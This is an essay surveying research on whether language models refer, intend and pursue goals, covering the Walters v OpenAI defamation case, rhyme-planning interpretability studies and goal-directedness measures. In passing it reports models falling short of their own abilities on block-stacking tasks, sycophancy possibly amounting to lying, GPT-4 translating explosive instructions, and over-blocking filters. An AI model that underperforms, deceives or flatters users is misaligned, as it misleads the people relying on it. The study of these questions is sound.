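Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. In their example, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and would naturally take her to mean the baseball bat, which would make her sentence true. Most people nevertheless judge that she said something false, because she was talking about an animal. Her intention seems to have partly determined what her word meant. They then extend the point to all words. Any set of marks could belong to countless possible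 languages, so something about the speaker has to connect the marks to the conventions of one of them.

They don't require the speaker to think about conventions. Sita only needs a concept of the animal, and a thought containing that concept must explain why she spoke. But they argue that a language model lacks even such implicit intentions. The model receives tokens, which often don't match meaningful units, and it starts from the same list of numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training adjusts it only to predict tokens. The same design can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and they see no way for the model to register that its data are language. In their view, people supply the meaning, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like an English sentence.

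Their point about "bat" holds only for the first step of the computation, before the model uses the surrounding text. After that, a model represents "bat" differently in a sentence about caves and in one about baseball. This undermines the claim that nothing inside the model could settle the ambiguity, though it doesn't prove that the model has the concept of an animal.

They have a better argument. In an imaginary language, English*, people write exactly the same sentences as in English but mean quite different things by them. A model trained on English* would end up with the same weights and produce the same text as one trained on English, so nothing inside the model can determine what its words are about. The same problem arises with Dennett and Haugeland's vending machine, which accepted quarters in America and quarter-balboas in Panama without any internal change. The example suggests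 that the meaning of a model's words depends partly on where they came from and how people use them, though one could instead conclude that they are about nothing.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen defend this second conclusion. In their example, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell, Lucy knows nothing about Peano except what she reads on an unreliable website, which is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she got his name from people who used it to refer to him. A language model also gets its words from people who used them to talk about things, so perhaps its words keep their public meaning too.

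Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as the website did. If she had just liked the sound of it and given it to her pet aardvark, "Peano" would refer to the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that an intention like this may be necessary, but they think it would have to be very slight, and that many speakers couldn't put it into words. They admit they can't show that models have it, but they see no clear argument that models don't.

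It is harder to tell whom a name refers to when many people share it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask which Muhammad a model refers to when it tells one of the millions of Muhammads his credit score. Many people are also called Mark Walters, and ChatGPT's description, a treasurer accused of embezzlement, fitted none of the relevant ones. In this case, though, the name plausibly referred to the radio host. He was a media spokesman for the foundation, so ChatGPT most likely produced his name because of texts linking the two. If so, the name referred to him for much the same reason that Lucy's false claim is about Peano.

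Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a new sentence could inherit its meaning from existing text. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into the copier by accident. A program that replaces names in existing sentences with other names might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name comes from earlier uses of "Plato", and the structure comes from the original sentence. A program that picked words at random could produce the same string only by chance, as wind might blow sand into letters. Modern language models are more like the name-replacing program, because they reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. On this account, the accusation against Walters was meaningful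 and false whether or not anyone meant it.

### Meaning from the designers

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the meaning of ChatGPT's answers to its makers' intentions. The essay describes a father and son, both named Samuel, who share an email account and get messages from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". No one at the bank is thinking of either of them, yet each message refers to one of them because the bank and its customers set up the system to work that way. Likewise, a thermostat's reading of 70.3 degrees is a true statement because the thermostat's makers designed it to report the temperature. ChatGPT's makers designed it to give true and relevant answers, so its answers can be true or false.

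This explains rather well why the accusation seems like a malfunction, but it is less clear that meaning depends on what the designers wanted. Lederman and Mahowald imagine two teams that build identical models, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be strange if only the first team's model produced meaningful sentences.

Even if the designers' intentions give the output its meaning, they don't make OpenAI the author of the accusation in the sense relevant to actual malice. The bank chose the wording of its message and knows what it tells each customer, whereas OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to produce true statements in general and had no view about this accusation.

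Defamation law does not require anyone to have meant the accusation. In 1910 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld an award to a barrister called Artemus Jones. A newspaper had published a story about a man of that name misbehaving in Dieppe, and its defence was that it had made him up. The judges held that the test was whether reasonable readers would take the story to be about the real Jones. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that ChatGPT's words mean nothing, readers could still take them to be about Walters, and his reputation could suffer.

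### A name that nobody had used before

Inherited meaning doesn't easily explain names that a model coins. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure and give facts about that person under a new name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take Starlight to be Robespierre. But nobody in the training text had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", so the name can't have inherited that reference. They also describe a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture from keyboard characters and names its parts. Those parts didn't exist until the model drew them, so no earlier text could have referred to them.

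Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*. They look elsewhere for human intentions that might give the new name its reference, and find four candidates.

| Whose intentions | Why Lederman and Mahowald doubt it |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's replies in training | A model without that training could probably coin names just as well |
| The model's creators | Two teams could build the same model for different purposes |
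| The user who wrote the prompt | A program could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer |
| The reader | Marks that the wind made in sand might then count as meaningful too |

They think the reader is the most promising of the four. In a version from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, text has whatever meaning would give the reader the most knowledge. This excludes marks made by the wind, because nobody learns anything from random marks. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the frogs, but the croak still wouldn't be the English word.

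If the model had intentions, the problem would disappear, because it would have meant "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, as people do when they introduce names. Lederman and Mahowald find this easiest to accept on a view like Dennett's, on which a system has beliefs and intentions if explanations in those terms are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to apply. For example, a model told that Lu is a professor of French history will probably write that Lu reads French and holds office hours. It is far easier to predict this by assuming the model believes Lu is a history professor than by calculating with its weights. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that coined names are some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions of this undemanding kind, which many philosophers also attribute to fish and spiders. They make no claim about consciousness.

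The Robespierre example is weaker than it looks because most of the description also fits his ally Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. If the model used "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, its answers about where Starlight was born and what he did for a living should consistently fit Robespierre. If it gave Robespierre's birthplace on one attempt and Saint-Just's on the next, as DeepSeek's chatbot gave different dates for Kalai's birthday, there would be no reason to say that the name referred to either man.

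The picture avoids that difficulty, but it may have a simpler explanation. Suppose the model writes, "Let's call the tower on the left Brindle." Every word except the last has a public meaning, and by English convention such a sentence names the thing it describes. The existing words might therefore determine what "Brindle" refers to. Lederman and Mahowald could fairly answer that this changes the standard theory, which requires the person introducing a name to intend something by it. But the change is fairly small, and a philosopher who doubts that models have intentions might well prefer it.

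Their argument also has limited bearing on the Walters case. The accusation contained no new names, so inherited meaning can account for it. And an intention to use a name for a tower is much simpler than the one Grice described, which involves the hearer's beliefs and how the hearer comes to hold them. A model could intend to use a name for something without having tried to make Riehl believe anything.

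### Liability without intentions

If AI programs have no intentions, legal rules that depend on intention may let companies escape liability by handing work to programs. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin discuss this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They would treat a program as an agent that acts for the people who design, deploy and use it, and hold those people to objective standards. The law already has several. It can presume that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do, or it can require reasonable care whatever they intended. (Whether an AI agent's own conduct can be reckless is a separate question, which the attack on a software project in July 2026 makes more pressing.)

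Ayres and Balkin would compare a chatbot that defames someone to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. The actual malice rule exists so that people won't be frightened out of discussing public affairs, and a program can't be frightened.

Their approach avoids the dispute about meaning and intention, since it works equally well whether or not models have the weak intentions that Lederman and Mahowald describe. It would have changed Walters's case less than one might expect, because negligence is already an objective standard and he lost on that too. But a design claim would have raised the better question of whether OpenAI could reasonably have stopped ChatGPT from summarizing a document it couldn't open. OpenAI's warnings might also have counted for less, because product law often expects a manufacturer to fix a hazard if it reasonably can, not just warn about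 it.

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care as a comparison of costs. A precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot makes 100 false accusations a month and each does $20,000 of harm on average. A filter that catches 80% of them prevents

0.8 × 100 × $20,000 = $1.6 million

of harm a month. A company that could run the filter for $1 million should do so, but one that would have to spend $3 million need not.

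The main objection is that the filter will also block true statements. A voter who asks about a politician's fraud conviction may get a refusal, because the model can't tell a real conviction from an invented one. That loss should count, but it falls on the public, while the company pays damages for false accusations, so a cautious company will block too much. Ayres and Balkin are right that a program can't be frightened, but its owner can be, and the actual malice rule protects readers as well as speakers. This seems a good reason to be careful about what the standard requires, but a weaker reason to keep actual malice unchanged, since that rule gives a company little incentive to prevent a false statement that nobody has reported yet.

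American legislatures may not be free to choose, because the actual malice rule comes from the Constitution's protection of speech. In May 2025, the same month as the Walters ruling, a federal judge in Florida considered whether that protection covers a chatbot's output. A mother had brought the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, after her teenage son's suicide. At that early stage, the judge wasn't prepared to hold that the output was speech, and she let claims about the product's design go ahead. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

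Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including a lack of actual malice, so the statute wouldn't have saved Walters's claim.

In England and Wales, a defamation claimant must show serious harm to their reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks that would be difficult where the only reader didn't believe the statement. English courts would also have to decide who, if anyone, had published it. Tedone expects the real test to come from cases in which people believe a false output and it spreads. An American suit against Google may be such a case. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says customers cancelled contracts after Google's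 AI-written search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

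## A model that chose its rhyme before writing the line

Nobody in the Walters case looked inside ChatGPT, and the judge didn't need to. But researchers can look inside a language model for evidence that it aims at something, because a company can record every number its own model computes and change those numbers while it runs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in March 2025, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small, fast model. One part of the study concerns a rhyming couplet.

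The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write such a line one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that Claude was doing the first.

Asking Claude whether it had planned the rhyme would not have settled the question. Elsewhere in the study, Claude correctly added 36 and 59. Inside the network, one series of steps estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is how people explain such sums but not what the network had done.

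### Finding "rabbit" before the line began

Single units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate much of Claude's internal computation using 30 million units called *features*, few of which are active at once. To find out what a feature stands for, the researchers look at the passages that activate it most. If nearly all of those passages mention rabbits, they label the feature "rabbit".

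They then worked backwards from "rabbit", the last word of the couplet, to find which features had made it more probable and which earlier features had activated those. They traced these to the line break after "grab it", before Claude had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes with "it", which had activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit".

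This was only a hypothesis about Claude, because the researchers had traced the mechanism in the replacement model. To test it, they changed the corresponding activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, Claude wrote a line ending in "green", although that doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

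The words in the middle of the line also depended on the planned word. The "rabbit" features made "like" more probable through features that are active before phrases such as "like a". Without "rabbit", the line no longer included the comparison.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when the word was "green", and described the light along the path of "a lone white rabbit" when it was "rabbit". One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word, and the 70% may include some near misses.

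The study shows that Claude can plan a rhyme, but it may not always do so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may have improvised the others, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. The researchers also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes.

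### How training on single words produces a plan

Pretraining can teach a model to prepare for a word that is still six words away, even though the loss scores one token at a time. When the network predicts a later word, it uses numbers that it computed at earlier positions, including the line break. An adjustment that lowers the loss on the last word of a line can therefore change what the network computes before the line starts. Guessing the rhyme early also helps the model predict the words in between, because a human poet with "rabbit" in mind is more likely to write "like a starving" before it.

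Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so its couplet can't show that prediction alone is enough. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, provide better evidence, because the 23 openly available models they tested include base models. They recorded a model's internal activity at the end of many first lines, some rhyming with "pain" and others with "sick", and calculated

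steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for "pain" lines − average activity for "sick" lines)

They then added this vector at a single token near the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "brick", the model normally wrote of a house "enduring every trick". With the vector added, it wrote of the house enduring "sun and rain". Nearly all the models steered this way produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

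Maar and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't involve changing the network. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word, and had the model fill it in without the first line. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must already have been leading to that rhyme. The effects were generally stronger after post-training, but base models show them too, so learning to predict text is evidently enough to make a model write towards a later word.

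### An intention or a forecast

The findings could mean that Claude intended to write "rabbit", but they also fit a prediction that the line would end with that word. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, a language model's predictions help produce the outcome, because the model writes by drawing words from them. Predicting "rabbit" therefore makes "rabbit" more likely to appear. The effect on "like" doesn't distinguish intention from prediction either, because a model that was only predicting what a poet would write should also predict a comparison on the way to "rabbit".

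The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared representations like this one with human intentions. In *#26 Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he explains five typical marks of an intention, drawing heavily on Bratman's account of plans. He doesn't treat them as a strict definition, and thinks a system might have some but not others.

An intention, such as the intention to buy milk, has a *directive function*, which means it is supposed to make the world match it. The "rabbit" features seem to qualify, since they cause the model to write "rabbit". But Williams points out that on some accounts a thing's function, like the heart's, depends on why it was selected and not just on its effects. In pretraining, a model predicts existing text rather than writing its own, so training can't have kept the "rabbit" features for producing good lines, though it may have kept them for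 predicting other people's. Post-training can score text that the model wrote itself, so it might keep features for what they lead the model to write.

On this view, the same mechanism could be a forecast in a base model and something closer to an intention in Claude. That is a little uncomfortable, because a researcher comparing the two networks might see no difference. But the view does give a reason to investigate whether post-training on a model's own poems changes how the features work.

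Two of Williams's marks are that people's intentions can be *distal*, like a plan to retire in thirty years, and *abstract*, like a plan to find a well-paid job of some kind. The "rabbit" features represent a word only a short way ahead, and they are slightly abstract if "hare" also satisfies them. Williams gives a better example of abstraction, *function vectors*, which are internal representations of a task. Researchers extracted one from a model that was giving opposites, such as "poor" for "rich". When they inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common", the model answered "rare".

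The case for intent is strong on *planning*. Someone who intends an end must also choose a means to it. In Claude, features for the rhyme activated features for words that fit it, and the chosen word then shaped the rest of the line.

Williams thinks the resemblance is weakest for *commitment*. An intention rules out the alternatives, and people don't usually reconsider it without a reason. At the line break, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, and both influenced what came next. Over ten attempts, the model might end the poem with "rabbit" seven times and with another word the other three. Always taking the most probable token would remove that variation, but both candidates would still influence the line.

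The line itself may supply some of the missing commitment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts out 70% likely to end on "rabbit" and 30% on "habit". Suppose also that "like" follows "His hunger was" in 80% of lines heading for "rabbit" and 10% of those heading for "habit". Once the model has written "like", the probability of "rabbit" is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.56 / 0.59

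or about 95%. The model has now nearly settled the matter, but it has done so by writing a word that it can't take back. A person who has made up their mind doesn't need to have started.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that people keep alternatives open too. A sensible planner often has a Plan B and may carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B available. Claude's switch to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" fits this description. But a planner with a Plan B still knows which plan is Plan A, and the switch would fit a ranked list of guesses equally well.

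A different intervention might distinguish a forecast from a commitment. A researcher could start the line for Claude with "His hunger was a powerful", which suits "habit". If the "rabbit" features were a forecast, they should fade, because the new words are evidence that the line won't end in "rabbit". If they were a commitment, the model should find another way to reach "rabbit", perhaps by continuing with "thing in a rabbit".

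The abstract of Williams's preprint, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, calls the result "mixed", which seems right. In another paper, he and his co-authors go further, arguing that at least some AI models may have the kinds of intention that authorship requires. Many philosophers say a model can't be the author of a poem because it has no intentions.

### Representations and dispositions to act

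Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Under their test, a system needs both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act.

They argue that models have representations according to each of the main theories they consider. Some theories require internal states that carry information about the world and cause behaviour. Others require the states to have the same structure as the things they represent, or to result from a process of selection, which training arguably is. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT. A simple program could read the model's record of the board with an error rate of 1.7%. The model did just as well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training data, so it can't have been reciting games it had memorized.

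Dispositions to act are harder to establish. On views like Dennett's, a system has desires if its behaviour is stable enough to be best explained as promoting certain goals. Goldstein and Levinstein think coding agents provide striking evidence of this. Such an agent can divide a task into smaller ones, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It often writes out a list of steps and then follows it.

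Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, and agents typically start each session with no memory of the last. Their behaviour may also be a patchwork of tendencies from pretraining, post-training and instructions, with no unified set of goals behind it. The point about users seems the weakest, since a builder who puts up a wall to a client's specification still intends to build it. Lack of memory isn't decisive either, since someone with severe amnesia can intend to make a cup of tea. The patchwork objection is more serious because it casts doubt on whether there is any goal to explain. They conclude that the question of models' dispositions to act "remains genuinely open".

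The most serious threat, in their view, may be instability. A small change in how a user words a question can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two possible answers. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the behaviour, and the inconsistencies are evidence of lying. A goal of pleasing users fits the sycophancy results, but this explanation could easily become impossible to disprove, because almost any reply might please somebody. To be useful, it would have to predict which replies a model won't give.

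A model can also represent something without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examines cases where a model answers a message literally and misses what the user was trying to achieve. The researchers could often read the user's aim from the model's internal activity even though the reply ignored it. When they strengthened related activity, the model acted on the aim. That aim was the user's, but a model could also represent a goal of its own without acting on it. Finding a representation of an outcome therefore isn't enough to show that the model is steering towards it, so the experiments that suppressed and replaced "rabbit" matter more than the discovery that the model represented the word.

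### What a feather can't tell you about flight

Goldstein and Levinstein expect progress to be easier on theories that define mental states by their internal role, because researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models. Friedman and Duede think this access is less useful than it seems. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would never work out that birds fly, because a researcher has to see wings in use before asking what feathers contribute.

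Friedman and Duede's main complaint is that internal methods are too fragile to tell similar mental states apart. People sometimes *accept* a claim for practical purposes without believing it. A defence lawyer, for example, may treat a client as innocent throughout a trial. Either a belief or a working assumption could guide what the lawyer says in court, so a researcher who found a state that represented the client as innocent wouldn't know which it was. The researcher could find out by changing the situation, perhaps by offering the lawyer a bet on whether the client is innocent or by asking again at home. Friedman and Duede would test models in a similar way, varying the prompt, the tools available and the earlier conversation. They would start from behaviour and use internal methods to help explain it.

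This is a fair criticism of the step from "rabbit" to an intention. All the evidence about "rabbit" comes from poems, and it doesn't show whether Claude would keep a planned word when doing so had a drawback. But the couplet also shows that behaviour isn't enough, since an improvising model could have written the same two lines. Maar and colleagues' test with the missing last word provides stronger evidence from text alone, by showing that the line leads to the rhyme. Researchers had to change something inside the network to show that a state at the line break was responsible.

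### How far ahead models plan

A rhyme is a very small goal. Williams's evidence, as Friedman and Duede summarize it, concerns outcomes at least ten tokens away, while an agent may work on a task for hours. Researchers have reported using a model's internal activity to predict the topic of a coming paragraph or features of a story it has yet to write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that such predictions don't establish planning. A program that prints the even numbers in order is predictable without planning anything. To count something as planning, they require an internal representation that causes the later word and also causes the model to write something earlier that prepares for it.

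The researchers looked for this kind of planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models from China. In one simple case, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights usually chose "an", but did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the planned word. In models that failed, making the corresponding features five times as active greatly increased the probability of "an".

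Couplets were harder. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found that even these models seldom planned far ahead. Steering a model towards a particular word could induce some longer planning in prose, and this worked better in larger models.

Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen-3 models, call implicit planning "universal", but the two studies disagree less than that suggests. In most of their models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Steering there may change the model's record of the sound it has to match without changing any choice of a particular word. Only two sizes of Google's Gemma models responded strongly to steering at the line break, where Claude's candidate words had appeared. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise finds that whether a model forms a distinct site for planning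 depends on its size and design. So writing towards a rhyming sound seems common, and choosing the word in advance seems less so.

The open models in these studies have at most 32 billion weights, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. Larger and newer models may well look further ahead, but they may also have less need to do so internally. An agent rereads its assigned task and any plan it has written at every step, so a goal can persist in the text without being stored in the network. A researcher could delete the written plan halfway through a task and see whether the agent still works toward the same result. If it does, the researcher could look for an internal state that takes the plan's place and test it using the method from the couplet experiment.

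## Measuring goals with a block-stacking task

An AI agent can do a task less well than it is able to, even when it can reread the instructions at every step. In early 2025, researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were unreliable. It measured each block once, wrote that it "should probably" take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

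The example comes from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025), which defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier studies mostly looked at how well a system achieved the goal, but a system can fail simply because the task is too hard for it.

### Comparing a model with its own best

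The blocks exist only in text. The model writes a command, such as "measure block A" or "stack D on A", and a program reports what happened. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a measurement is typically off by about 10% of the block's height. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks.

The main ability this requires is estimating heights, so the researchers tested that separately. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash got readings of 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm for a block and answered with their average, 9.26. The true height was 9.46, so its error was 0.20 cm. Once they had a collection of such errors for a model, the researchers simulated 10,000 rounds of the tower task. In each round, a program added errors from the collection to the true heights of the blocks, chose the two that then seemed tallest, and recorded how tall that tower would really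 be. The average is the predicted height for a model that measured as carefully in the full task as it did in the separate test. The model's score is

GD = (actual height − random height) / (predicted height − random height)

where the random height is the average for two blocks picked at random. A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

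For example, suppose there are three blocks, 10, 8 and 7 cm tall. The possible towers are 18, 17 and 15 cm, so picking at random gives 16.67 cm on average. Suppose also that a model averages four readings when its only job is to estimate a height. At that accuracy it would mistake the 7 cm block for the taller of the two shorter ones about 3% of the time. (To keep the sums short, assume it always recognizes the tallest block.) Its predicted height is 0.97 × 18 + 0.03 × 17, or 17.97 cm. But in the tower task it takes only one reading of each block, makes the mistake 17% of the time, and averages 17.83 cm. Its score is

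(17.83 − 16.67) / (17.97 − 16.67) = 1.16 / 1.30 ≈ 0.89

A second model that took only one reading in both tests would build equally poor towers but score 1, because the researchers would conclude that it can't measure any better. The method therefore detects only the carelessness that appears when a job becomes part of a larger one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. That assumption is a little awkward, because they also use the number of readings in the height test as a separate measure of goal-directedness.

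The researchers used the same method for three harder tasks. In one, the model was given the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. The researchers separately tested how many arrangements it could generate, how accurately it calculated their heights, and whether it chose the best one. Another task also required it to build the towers. The program had a 20% chance of replacing each command with a random one and a 20% chance of adding a distracting Wikipedia passage to its report. The last task combined all of these steps with measuring the blocks.

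### Which models fell short

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of them old by now. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the small gap could be due to chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

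GPT-4 and GPT-4o show how the score differs from ordinary performance. Both were nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the plan. They therefore scored lower than models that were worse at building to a given plan.

A long conversation can make a model less accurate, which might have explained the results. To check, the researchers gave the Gemini models the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organize the same work themselves, so length wasn't the main cause. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a further test in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score measures a fairly general tendency and not just a quirk of one prompt.

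The researchers either encouraged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" or told it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Encouragement improved its towers somewhat and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, its towers were well below the predicted height, which is a little surprising for one of the two best models.

A model with a low score may still be pursuing a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short and finish promptly, an objective that conflicts with measuring a block ten times. They compare this with a person who saves energy while doing a job.

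### Goals as predictions

The block-stacking study needs tasks that divide neatly into parts. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a formula that doesn't. Their idea is that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal predicts what it does. A *utility function*, U, represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The prediction is that the system will choose an action with probability

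p(action) proportional to exp(β × expected U of that action)

where β says how reliably it chooses the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and a very large β means that it nearly always chooses the best. The measure is

MEG = the largest average, over all values of β, of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because the predictions assume as little as possible beyond the goal.) The formula compares the best prediction based on the goal with a prediction that every action is equally likely.

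In the researchers' example, a mouse can go left or right, cheese is on one side, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives the correct 80%. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, while guessing 50/50 scores −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would have a MEG of 0. A mouse that always went towards the cheese, or always avoided it, would have a MEG of 0.69, because its behaviour could be predicted perfectly from where the cheese is.

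The measure doesn't separate goals from abilities, because a mouse with a blocked nose might want cheese badly and still score 0.19. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the outcome is the action itself, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. One could then say that such a language model's goal was to write exactly what it wrote. MacDermott and colleagues accept that we would learn little from measuring a model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

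### Outcomes that give a reason to act

Predicting that a mouse will reach the cheese doesn't show that the cheese is why it moves. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that gets closer to Davidson's question about which reason someone acted on. An agent intends an outcome O of its action a if some other action a′ would have been just as good for it had O been guaranteed anyway. In symbols,

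expected U of a ≤ expected U of a′ with O guaranteed

Sometimes only several outcomes together provide enough reason to act, as when someone gives to charity partly to help, partly to impress friends and partly for the tax deduction. The full definition therefore allows O to be a set of outcomes, but requires the smallest set that makes a′ as good as the action taken. Otherwise side effects, such as the charity's unwanted newsletter, would count as intended too.

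Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose, using invented figures, that the insurance pays $20,000, the garage is worth $5,000 to Bob, and he doesn't care about the car. He then gains $15,000 by setting the fire. The table shows what he would gain by leaving the garage alone if one of the fire's outcomes were going to happen anyway.

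| Outcome guaranteed without Bob's help | Bob's gain from doing nothing | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurance pays out | $20,000 | Yes, as his end |
| The garage burns down, so the insurance pays | $15,000 | Yes, as a means |
| Alice's car is destroyed | $0 | No, it is a side effect |

If lightning were about to burn down the garage, Bob could put away his matches. If a falling tree were about to crush Alice's car, he would still need the fire. (This is what lawyers call direct intent. The law sometimes also treats a nearly certain side effect as intended, which would be bad news for Bob.)

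A researcher usually doesn't know a system's utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a test based on behaviour, in which the researcher guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system acts differently. They apply it to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still went to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped going to the end once it had the coin.

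The test is harder to apply to a language model. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued when the user said "apple". In another conversation, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, this change shows that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

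But in a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A researcher can guarantee an outcome in a conversation only by adding words, and those words can change the reply for other reasons. The same doubt applies to the heart attack example, since medical advice often says to call an ambulance first and then chew an aspirin. A model that only continued such advice would also have changed its answer.

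### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

All three methods start with a goal that a researcher has thought of. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this makes objective measurement impossible. A mouse going for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Somebody could always describe the goal in more detail, and the same observations will fit many of the descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, published the same year, similarly argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on a choice of "reference frame", including where one draws the line between the agent and its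 surroundings.

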